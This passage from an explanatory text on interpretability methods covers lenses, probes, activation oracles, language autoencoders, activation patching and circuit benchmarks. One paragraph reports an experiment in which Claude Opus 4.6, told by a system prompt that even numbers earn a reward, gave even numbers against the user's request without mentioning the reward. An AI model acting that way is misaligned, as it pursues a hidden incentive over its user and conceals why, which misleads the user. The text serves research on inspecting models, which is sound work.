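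Older evidence also counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It found that explanations based on the components were more complete and easier to understand. Cammarata could reply that architectures have improved since then, and the retrained InceptionV1 supports this. But the result is a reason not to assume that neurons are the right units in every network.

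### Features that curve

Neurons and autoencoder features are each a single number that can be high or low, but some of what networks represent doesn't fit on a single scale. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects examples from many studies. In language models, the days of the week and the months of the year form loops, and the years of history lie along a smooth curve. In image models, colours form surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness.

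A loop needs at least two numbers. Suppose that a network places the days evenly around a circle, starting with Monday, so that day k has the coordinates

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

The first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't distinguish them, but the two coordinates together identify every day. They also make arithmetic easy, because moving three days forward from any day is a rotation of about 154 degrees. The small transformer that learned clock arithmetic, described earlier, used waves in a similar way.

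An autoencoder applied to this circle might produce seven features, one for each day, and a model might equally have seven such neurons. Correct labels for these units would let a reader predict which one responds to "Thursday", but not that Thursday lies between Wednesday and Friday, or that a given rotation moves every day forward by the same amount. Someone who knows about the circle can also predict the result of an intervention that the labels don't cover. If the network uses the circle to calculate dates, turning the activation by a seventh of a full rotation should shift its answer by one day. This prediction needs testing in each case, because a curved shape in the activations doesn't by itself prove that later layers use it.

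Similar structures appear in image models. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a method that extracts small groups of dimensions instead of single directions. In one such group, the model represents a rabbit, with its ears in one part of the space and its face in another. When a wolf walks in a video, the activations within the group move with it.

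Balsam doesn't expect any one unit of analysis to suit a whole network. MLPs, where the nonlinear function gives every neuron its own axis, already seem fairly sparse and manageable. For the residual stream, which has no such axes, Balsam favours groups of dimensions, and for attention, methods that break up the weights.

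## What is the network holding in mind before it answers?

The residual stream carries what a language model has worked out so far from one layer to the next, so it is a natural place to look for steps that never appear in the text. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model seems to need the idea of a spider, but neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Someone who saw "spider" appear halfway through the network could predict the answer "8", and could also predict that the answer would change to "6" if an investigator replaced that idea with "ant".

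### Probes

To build a probe (a small classifier) that detects Japan in a network's activations, a researcher collects texts about Japan and texts about other things, runs the network on all of them, and saves the activations from one layer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The simplest probe uses the difference between the two groups' average activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations average (5, 5) for texts about Japan and (2, 1) for the others. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The averages along this direction are 7 and 2, so the probe classifies any text above the midpoint, 4.5, as being about Japan. Many probes instead learn the direction and the threshold by gradient descent. Researchers test both kinds by how well they classify new texts.

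A probe can always read a piece of information correctly even if the network never uses it. Suppose the smoke alarm had an extra hidden neuron that copied sensor 1 but connected to the output with a weight of 0. A probe could read sensor 1 perfectly from this neuron, but changing the neuron's value would never affect the alarm. A probe's success therefore shows only that the information is present in a readable form. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes too.

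Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from its own training. Activations usually contain enough information to identify the current word, so a large probe could memorise which words are verbs. A control task measures how much it can memorise. The researcher gives each word the same random label every time it appears, then trains an identical probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned them, so any success is due to the probe. If a probe scored 95% on verbs and 90% on random labels, memorisation could explain most of its accuracy. A score of 95% against 55% would be much better evidence that the network represents verbs, though the network still might not use that information to reach its answer.

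### The logit lens

A lens translates an activation into a ranked list of every word in the vocabulary, so unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples.

The logit lens applies the model's unembedding matrix, W_U, to the residual stream after a middle layer, h, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling step the model applies just before its output. The logit lens requires no training, but it works only if the middle layer stores concepts along the same directions as the last layer. Suppose the unembedding matrix has the row (1, 0) for "table" and (0, 1) for "spider". If a middle layer stores "spider" along (1, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 1), the logit lens decodes the middle layer's "spider" as "table".

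The assumption is reasonable in late layers, which have little left to change. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), earlier research found that the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens is meant to fix this by training a linear map for each layer to match the model's final prediction. That target is wrong for finding hidden steps because, on the prompt about webs, the map does best if it reads "8" from an activation that so far contains only the spider. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, reports that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead to the output.

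### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which describes an activation by its effect on what the model might say. A Jacobian, as explained earlier, records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream at token position t in layer ℓ. The output is the stream after the final layer at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. The lens averages this matrix and then applies the usual final steps:

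J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The team averaged over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text to get one fixed matrix, J, for each layer. This matrix takes the place of all the later layers. In the example with the table, if J has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), it turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the lens correctly reads "spider". The logit lens is the special case where J changes nothing.

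Averaging over contexts matters because a single Jacobian mixes up what an activation represents with how the network uses it in the current prompt. In the prompt about legs, strengthening "spider" might mainly raise the logit for "8", and in a passage about silk it might raise the logit for "web". These effects differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging shrinks them. Strengthening "spider" should also make the word "spider" itself more likely in many contexts, so the average keeps this effect.

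Including later positions matters for a similar reason. After a passage about an animal that spins webs, a model may not output "spider" next, but could easily do so a sentence later. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) supports this account, arguing that the lens picks out directions whose effects stay consistent across positions and contexts. It finds that in open models these effects are more consistent than those of random directions.

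The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be produced by adding a small number of these directions in positive amounts. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

### Swapping the hidden step

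A readout could show "spider" even if the model doesn't use it to answer, like the unused neuron in the smoke alarm. To rule this out, the team edited the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions each activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. An activation with 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would then have 0.5 of "spider" and 4 of "ant". After they did this at every token position, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

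The team repeated the experiment on 50 questions with an unspoken step, each time replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the model uses the step before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" swap worked by changing the answer directly, because the "spider" direction contained a little of "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

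If the network stores a concept once for many purposes, a single edit to it should also change the answers to several questions. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test with four prompts about France. After the same edit replaced "France" with "China", the model gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan.

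This example worked unusually well. Only 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words produced the matching answer. Doubling the strength of the edit raised that to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words may not match how the model represents them.

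The lens can still follow mental arithmetic. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. At the last token, "21" reaches the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the network, "42" at about 79%, and "49" only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these depths matter for the calculation. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The copied sentence contained nothing about the calculation, but the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

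The team also combined the lens with probes to separate information the model uses from information that is only present. For 90 two-step questions, they built a probe for each hidden step by averaging activations from other prompts that implied the same step, then subtracting the average for all steps. They split each probe into a part made of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part explained only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the team also held the relevant J-lens directions at their original values. Most of what the probe picked up was therefore related to the hidden step but had little effect on the answer.

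### What the model can do without it

To see which abilities depend on the J-space, the team removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Most next-word predictions on ordinary text stayed the same. Even the heaviest edit barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a passage. But accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, and translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

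The model's accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The written steps plausibly stored the intermediate results that the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

Sometimes the model uses the same fact in two ways, only one of which depends on the J-space. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

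Line lengths are a more serious problem for anyone relying on the lens. Claude can break lines at a consistent width, which requires it to track how many characters it has written. While it does this, the readout contains essentially no numbers. They appear only if a question requires the count. An investigator who saw no numbers in the readout might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't counting.

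This division resembles global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the human brain run outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, to write *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call the finding a landmark but also point out differences from the brain. The brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which a single forward pass lacks. And 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items that human working memory usually holds, although many of the 25 may be aspects of the same idea. Anthropic says that none of the results show whether Claude feels anything.

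### Nanda's working memory

Neel Nanda, who also contributed to the commentary, considers the comparison with the brain the least interesting of the paper's claims. He argues from first principles that a model should have some kind of working memory. The natural way to compute (3 + 4) × 2 in one forward pass is to calculate 7 first, although 7 appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The 7 has to be in the residual stream, because that is the bottleneck between layers.

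If many parts of the network can produce a concept and many others can use it, sharing one direction for that concept is efficient, much as it helps programmers to agree on a common data format. Saying the word is one way a model can use a concept, which would explain why the shared direction is related to that word. Nanda's team reproduced the paper's core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and Nanda is convinced that this working memory exists.

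Nanda is more cautious about the J-lens, which only approximates that memory. It will miss some concepts and show others that are not there, so Nanda expects it to be more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

There is another possible explanation for the swap results. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to reach Paris, without identifying France as a separate step. Swapping "France" would then work by changing the Frenchness, and swapping "Paris" in the same layers should work about as well. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the hidden step was much more effective than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. But on some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, the two swaps had similar effects. The evidence for a separate step is therefore strong for Claude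 overall, but an investigator would still need to check for one with a particular prompt and model.

Nanda also distinguishes between finding a network's variables and finding its algorithms. The lens finds variables, so it can show that Opus 4.5 reaches 21, then 42, then 49, but not how it adds 4 and 17. For the small clock-arithmetic network, a readout of "2" for 9 + 5 wouldn't reveal the waves the network uses to compute it. Someone who knows the variables can predict that changing 21 to 31 should change the final answer to 69, but not which sums the network will get wrong.

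Some variables may be exceptions, in that they indicate which operation the model is carrying out. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team found that tokens meaning "what does this mean" appear in the lens on ambiguous sentences. These tokens also seem to affect how the model interprets those sentences, though the result is preliminary.

### Improving the lens

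The Qwen finding also shows how much the readout depends on the vocabulary. The J-lens has one direction per token, so a concept that takes several tokens has no direction of its own. A model that splits numbers into digits, for example, has no token for twenty-two. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to the standard lens for longer words and phrases.

The lens also works only in some layers. In the last few, it mostly shows the next word, and in roughly the first third, it mostly shows noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the early layers had nothing to find or the lens was failing. *R-lens* provides good evidence that the lens was failing. The R-lens changes the backward pass so that fewer errors build up between the last layer and the early ones. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, whereas the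 J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14. On nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens direction for a hidden step also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced another version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The ordinary J-lens gives every token position equal weight, although some positions produce very noisy Jacobians. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters (eight per layer, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*) and averages the Jacobians within each one. It then combines the averages using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also includes the R-lens's change to the backward pass and filters out words that appear for no good reason. It still uses a single matrix per layer. In tests, the J++ lens found hidden steps more reliably than either of the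 earlier lenses, but Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

These improvements may not help with very small models. The forum post *J-Lens* reports that the plain logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. Fitting the J-lens to five times as much text made little difference. The R-lens also had no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest models its developers tested. This may be because small models do too little silent reasoning for these lenses to find, but the experiments don't establish that.

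### Models that describe activations

A ranked list of words is a poor way to express a thought such as "this user's first language is probably Russian", so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in sentences.

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It is often a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. The researcher inserts the saved activations into the oracle's prompt, in place of some of the tokens, and adds a question. Training requires questions whose answers are already known. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) identifies hallucination and vagueness as important problems, and its improved training method made the oracles only marginally more capable. An oracle may also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in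 which case a correct answer is no evidence that the model under study had worked it out.

The answers also come without any measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested five ways to estimate confidence, using models trained to have a secret word that never appeared in their output. The best one had the oracle score each word on a list of candidates, which also raised its accuracy. This is useful only if the investigator can list the possible answers in advance.

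A natural language autoencoder can be trained without questions that have known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. The first turns an activation, h, into a short description, and the second turns the description back into an activation, ĥ. The loss is the reconstruction error, |h − ĥ|². The method resembles a sparse autoencoder with ordinary text in place of the dictionary. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

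The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. Well before the reply, the descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian as the user's real first language. The team suspected faulty training data and found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

However, nothing in the loss rewards a true description. It only has to help the second model rebuild the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives error rates for Anthropic's autoencoder and for smaller ones that its authors trained on Qwen2.5-7B. Claude judged whether each claim fitted the text that the model had been reading:

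| Autoencoder | Claims tested | Share judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Themes | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Named people, places and things | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Specific details | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before the main training | All | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after the main training | All | 7.6% |

Both halves of an autoencoder first learn from descriptions that Claude writes after reading the texts. In one experiment, the Qwen team asked Claude to write false descriptions. Although 99.3% of the resulting autoencoder's claims were implausible, it captured 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal one. So good reconstruction is not evidence that a description is true. Reconstruction may have stayed good because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word provides much of the information needed to rebuild the activation.

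These error rates cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model was working out are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend giving more weight to broad themes and to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, then testing them with other methods.

The team tested one such claim by editing a description. A system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at that token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change.

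## Which internal parts caused the decision?

Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the residual stream changed Claude's answer from "8" to "6", so the idea of a spider helped cause the answer. The swap doesn't show which attention heads and MLPs produced that idea, or which ones turned it into a number. To find out, researchers alter the output of particular components and measure how the answer changes.

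### Removing a component

Ablation removes or neutralises an internal component, most simply by setting its activation to zero. The smoke alarm's hidden neuron is 1 when both sensors are off, and setting it to zero makes the alarm sound all the time.

Mean ablation uses the component's average activation instead. If both sensors are off 90% of the time and one is fully on the other 10%, the neuron's average is 0.9. Fixing the neuron at 0.9 makes y equal 0.1 for every input, so the alarm never sounds, which is the opposite of the effect of setting the neuron to zero.

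Setting activations to zero is just as arbitrary in a language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation of earlier ones.

Both kinds of ablation also remove everything a component does. On the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a component might help the model recognise that the text is English, that it is about an athlete, or that the athlete is Jordan. Removing it could lower the score for "basketball" in any of these cases.

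### Three runs

Activation patching is more selective because the replacement comes from a similar prompt. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes "Tiger Woods plays the sport of".
3. In the patched run, it processes the Woods prompt again, but with one activation copied from the clean run.

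If the patch moves the answer from "golf" towards "basketball", the copied activation carried information about which athlete or sport was involved. The usual measure is the difference between the two logits, which gives a recovery score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose "basketball" leads "golf" by 4 in the clean run and trails it by 2 in the corrupted run. If patching one MLP gives "basketball" a lead of 1, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean lead.

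Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust logit differences more than probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But a logit difference can also be misleading. In the example above, a patch that damaged the model until the two logits were equal would score (0 + 2) / 6 = 0.33 without restoring any knowledge of basketball. Looking at the two logits separately would show this.

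The result also depends on the pair of prompts. Both prompts above ask for a sport, so patching between them cannot find the components that detect that a sport should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian translation locates those that represent the language.

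### Sufficient or necessary

The three runs above test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction, from the Woods run into the Jordan run, tests whether the original activation was necessary to keep it. Researchers call these tests denoising and noising. They can give opposite results, as two small circuits with parts A and B show:

| How the output depends on A and B | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
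|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect | Answer lost |
| It needs either one | Answer restored | No effect |

Either sensor alone can set off the smoke alarm, so switching one off when both were on had no effect. Someone who ran only that test would miss both sensors. If a circuit needs both parts, restoring only one has no effect, so someone who ran only the restoring test would miss both parts.

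A component can be enough to restore the answer without being the whole mechanism. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings back the answer, because that activation already reflects both words and the head's output. Restoring only the head does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. The corrupting test identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

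### Locating a fact

To answer the question about Jordan, a model has to combine "Michael" with "Jordan", retrieve the sport, and move it to the last position, where it makes the prediction. In 2022, Meng and colleagues proposed that the retrieval happens in the middle MLP layers, at the subject's last token, here "Jordan". Attention heads would then have to carry the result to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues based their proposal on patching, but they corrupted the subject by adding random noise to its embedding instead of replacing it with another name.

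Zhang and Nanda (2023) tried both kinds of corruption on GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, recovery had a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped in a related subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak almost disappeared. Depending on how many layers they restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

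Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never reaches on real text, and they recommend swapping instead. They don't dismiss the results with noise, however, and swapping gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model. Middle MLPs may still retrieve facts, but the sharp peak is weaker evidence for this than it first appeared.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that where patching located a fact did not predict where editing the weights worked. This is surprising because the place where a fact is located would seem to be the best place to change it. Quanta Magazine likewise reports that even with strong evidence that a concept is in one part of a model, changing a different part can sometimes alter what the model has learned about it.

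One possible reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose the middle layers give "basketball" a lead of 3. An edit that makes a much later layer subtract 5 from that lead will change the answer, even if that layer previously had nothing to do with the fact. Patching measures what carried the answer in the original network, so a mental model based on it can be right about that and still be a poor guide to which edits will change the answer.

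### A shortcut through the gradient

Patching every component separately takes a run for each one. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but about 32,500 connections along which one component's output can reach another. Attribution patching estimates all their effects at once from the gradient. The version in *Conversations* (2025) is:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient in the corrupted run

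This requires one run on each prompt and one backward pass, however many components there are. When the activation is a vector, the multiplication is a dot product.

Attribution patching assumes that the gradient stays the same between the two activations. In the smoke alarm, y = 1 − ReLU(z), where z is the neuron's input before the ReLU. With both sensors on, z is −1 and y is 1. Patching in the value from a run with both sensors off changes z to 1 and lowers y to 0. But the gradient at z = −1 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change.

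Integrated gradients, the method used earlier to score inputs, can fix this by averaging the gradient between the two activations. As z rises from −1 to 1, the gradient is 0 for the first half and −1 for the second, so the average is −0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives −1, the true effect. On real networks, researchers average over a few steps, which takes more computation than a single gradient but far less than patching every part. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends a version of this method as its default.

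Arora and colleagues used RelP to find circuits of neurons. RelP needs only one backward pass, during which it treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers set by the current input. On a subject-verb agreement test, they found about 200 neurons that accounted for nearly all of the model's behaviour. RelP also did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting they tried.

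Neither these methods nor exact patching handles interactions well, because they score each part separately. If both sensors are initially off, restoring either one raises y by 1, but restoring both also raises it by only 1.

### A circuit for choosing a name

The best-known circuit found by patching completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" in 99.3% of such prompts. The average lead is 3.56 logits, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. A simple rule would produce this answer: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left.

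Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. To do this, they introduced path patching, which changes what one component sends to a chosen target while leaving its other routes unchanged. Ordinary patching can miss important components. When Zhang and Nanda later patched one head at a time and measured the effect by logit difference, they detected only one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output.

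The finished circuit has 26 attention heads of seven types:

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Records at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | Connects the second "John" to the first and signals a repeat |
| Induction | Uses the record at "went" to signal the same repeat |
| S-inhibition | Carries the signal to the final "to" and turns the name movers away from "John" |
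| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. These heads carry both the name and the position of the first "John", and the position matters more. The position appears to come from the duplicate token and induction heads. When the team replaced the output of those earlier heads with their output on a sentence that had a different repeated name in the same position, the result hardly changed.

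When the team removed all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because backup heads started copying the name. Researchers call this self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda report that in another study, the replacements made up for about 70% of what was lost. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the right answer's lead would lower the lead by only 0.6. So a small effect from ablation is poor evidence that a component was unimportant. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learned to compensate because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

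The circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the original logit difference when every other head was replaced by its average. But a circuit can pass this test and still omit an alternative route, so the team removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the damage. Removing random heads or whole types of heads gave similar results in both. But a deliberate search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap between the two of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference. The explanation also leaves out the MLPs, although GPT-2 fails at the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

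Wang and colleagues could still use the circuit to predict a new mistake. Since the circuit depends on detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name should cause errors. The team therefore added a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts and 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. The team admit that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the network on them. But the experiment is a fair test of a mental model, because they used the mechanism to predict behaviour on new inputs.

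### More than one circuit

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, dispute the assumption that there is a single circuit to find. They trained a program to select connections in GPT-2 that could do the naming task with everything else set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always gave the right name the higher score. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two combined. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

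The team then found 20 good circuits, and even one with just three connections. None of those three was essential, because the program could still find good circuits when any one was excluded. Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one of many valid accounts, and that the circuits overlap too little to consist of a common core plus optional extras.

They also argue that this differs from self-repair, in which spare parts become active only after damage, but their own figures leave room for doubt. With the first circuit's connections removed, the rest of GPT-2 chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Yet the rest includes more than 90% of the second circuit, which works perfectly when everything else is disabled. The second circuit's success on its own therefore doesn't establish that it does the same job when the whole network is running. A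 program choosing from 32,500 connections may also assemble a solution that the network doesn't normally use.

The usual tests may not distinguish these cases. Replacing everything outside a circuit gives the remaining parts unusual inputs, so a circuit can score well because it handles those inputs well. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of same-sized circuits found by four automated methods in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better standard score did worse on new prompts. Doing worse meant matching the model's answers less often on three of the four tasks, and giving fewer correct answers on the fourth, which involves comparing years. Restoring some of the model's normal signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors of this kind.

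Some disagreement is expected because the score compares whole probability distributions and the check compares only answers, but the loss in accuracy could be large. In a separate test, the team made variants of a published circuit for comparing years by replacing some of its connections with others from outside the circuit. When the team set the excluded signals to zero, the worse variant scored better in 53.4% of pairs. In those pairs, it gave a correct answer about 26 percentage points less often than the other variant.

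### Comparing the methods

Until recently, each new method for finding circuits came with its own tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark with four tasks: the naming task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The benchmark uses each method to build circuits of many sizes, starting from 0.1% of a model's connections. It then replaces activations outside the circuit with those from a different prompt and measures how much of the model's logit difference remains.

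One of its two measures, the circuit-model distance, is 0 if the circuits behave exactly like the full model. The other rewards circuits for doing the task well, and these can differ a great deal. Leaving out components such as the negative name movers can make a circuit favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Such a circuit performs well but explains the model badly, so the distance is the better measure for someone building a mental model. Results on three of the tests, including later entries that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, collected, look like this:

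| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Later: four methods combined | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Later: unstable connections filtered out | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

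Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples, and adding up separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections change together. In these tests, the later entries improved only slightly on the best original scores, which left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions in the larger Llama-3.1, filtering scored 0.45, much worse than integrated gradients at 0.14.

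In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB. A month later, *Circuit Fingerprints* matched the gradient methods on MIB's measures with a different approach based on the geometry of the answer tokens.

A low distance shows that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour under these replacements, but not that it is the right circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer. Researchers therefore also test their methods on small transformers trained to contain a known circuit. In MIB's version of this test, the best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

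### When does a network implement an algorithm?

A list of important heads doesn't show what algorithm the network uses. If a model adds two-digit numbers correctly, that is only weak evidence that it carries the one, because many other methods give the same sums. Causal abstraction sets a stricter standard, requiring each step of the proposed algorithm to match some part of the network. Changing a step on paper and making the corresponding change in the network must always lead to the same answer.

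In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the algorithm adds 17 + 25. The units add up to 12, so it carries 1 and outputs 42. In 30 + 47, it carries 0. Using the carry from the second sum in the first would change 42 to 32. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by copying the activations that supposedly represent the carry from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25. If the network also answers 32, the claim that these activations represent the carry has passed one test. The researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of sums, and the score is the share of swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

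MIB's second set of tests measures this. The best method overall, distributed alignment search, uses training to find directions in the activations where the swaps give the predicted answer. In Llama-3.1, it did well on a proposed algorithm for multiple-choice questions, in which the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. At the best layer, swapping the position gave the predicted answer 91% of the time. For the carry, the best layer reached only 65% in Llama and 35% in Gemma-2, which was no better than chance. The models may not carry the one, or they may represent the carry in a form that the method can't find. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw entries of the activation vectors.

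A more flexible method for matching steps to activations can raise the scores. In later results from Arad and colleagues, nonlinear methods raised Llama's average score for identifying a city's country from 58% to 70%. The nonlinear method that entrants tried on the carry did no better than before. Arad and colleagues also warn that a very flexible method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. The method may have learned the algorithm itself, much as a large probe can memorise which words are verbs.

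MIB also leaves out every question the model answers wrongly. An algorithm could therefore get a perfect score without helping anyone predict when the model will make a mistake.

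## What does a nearly complete explanation of a network look like?

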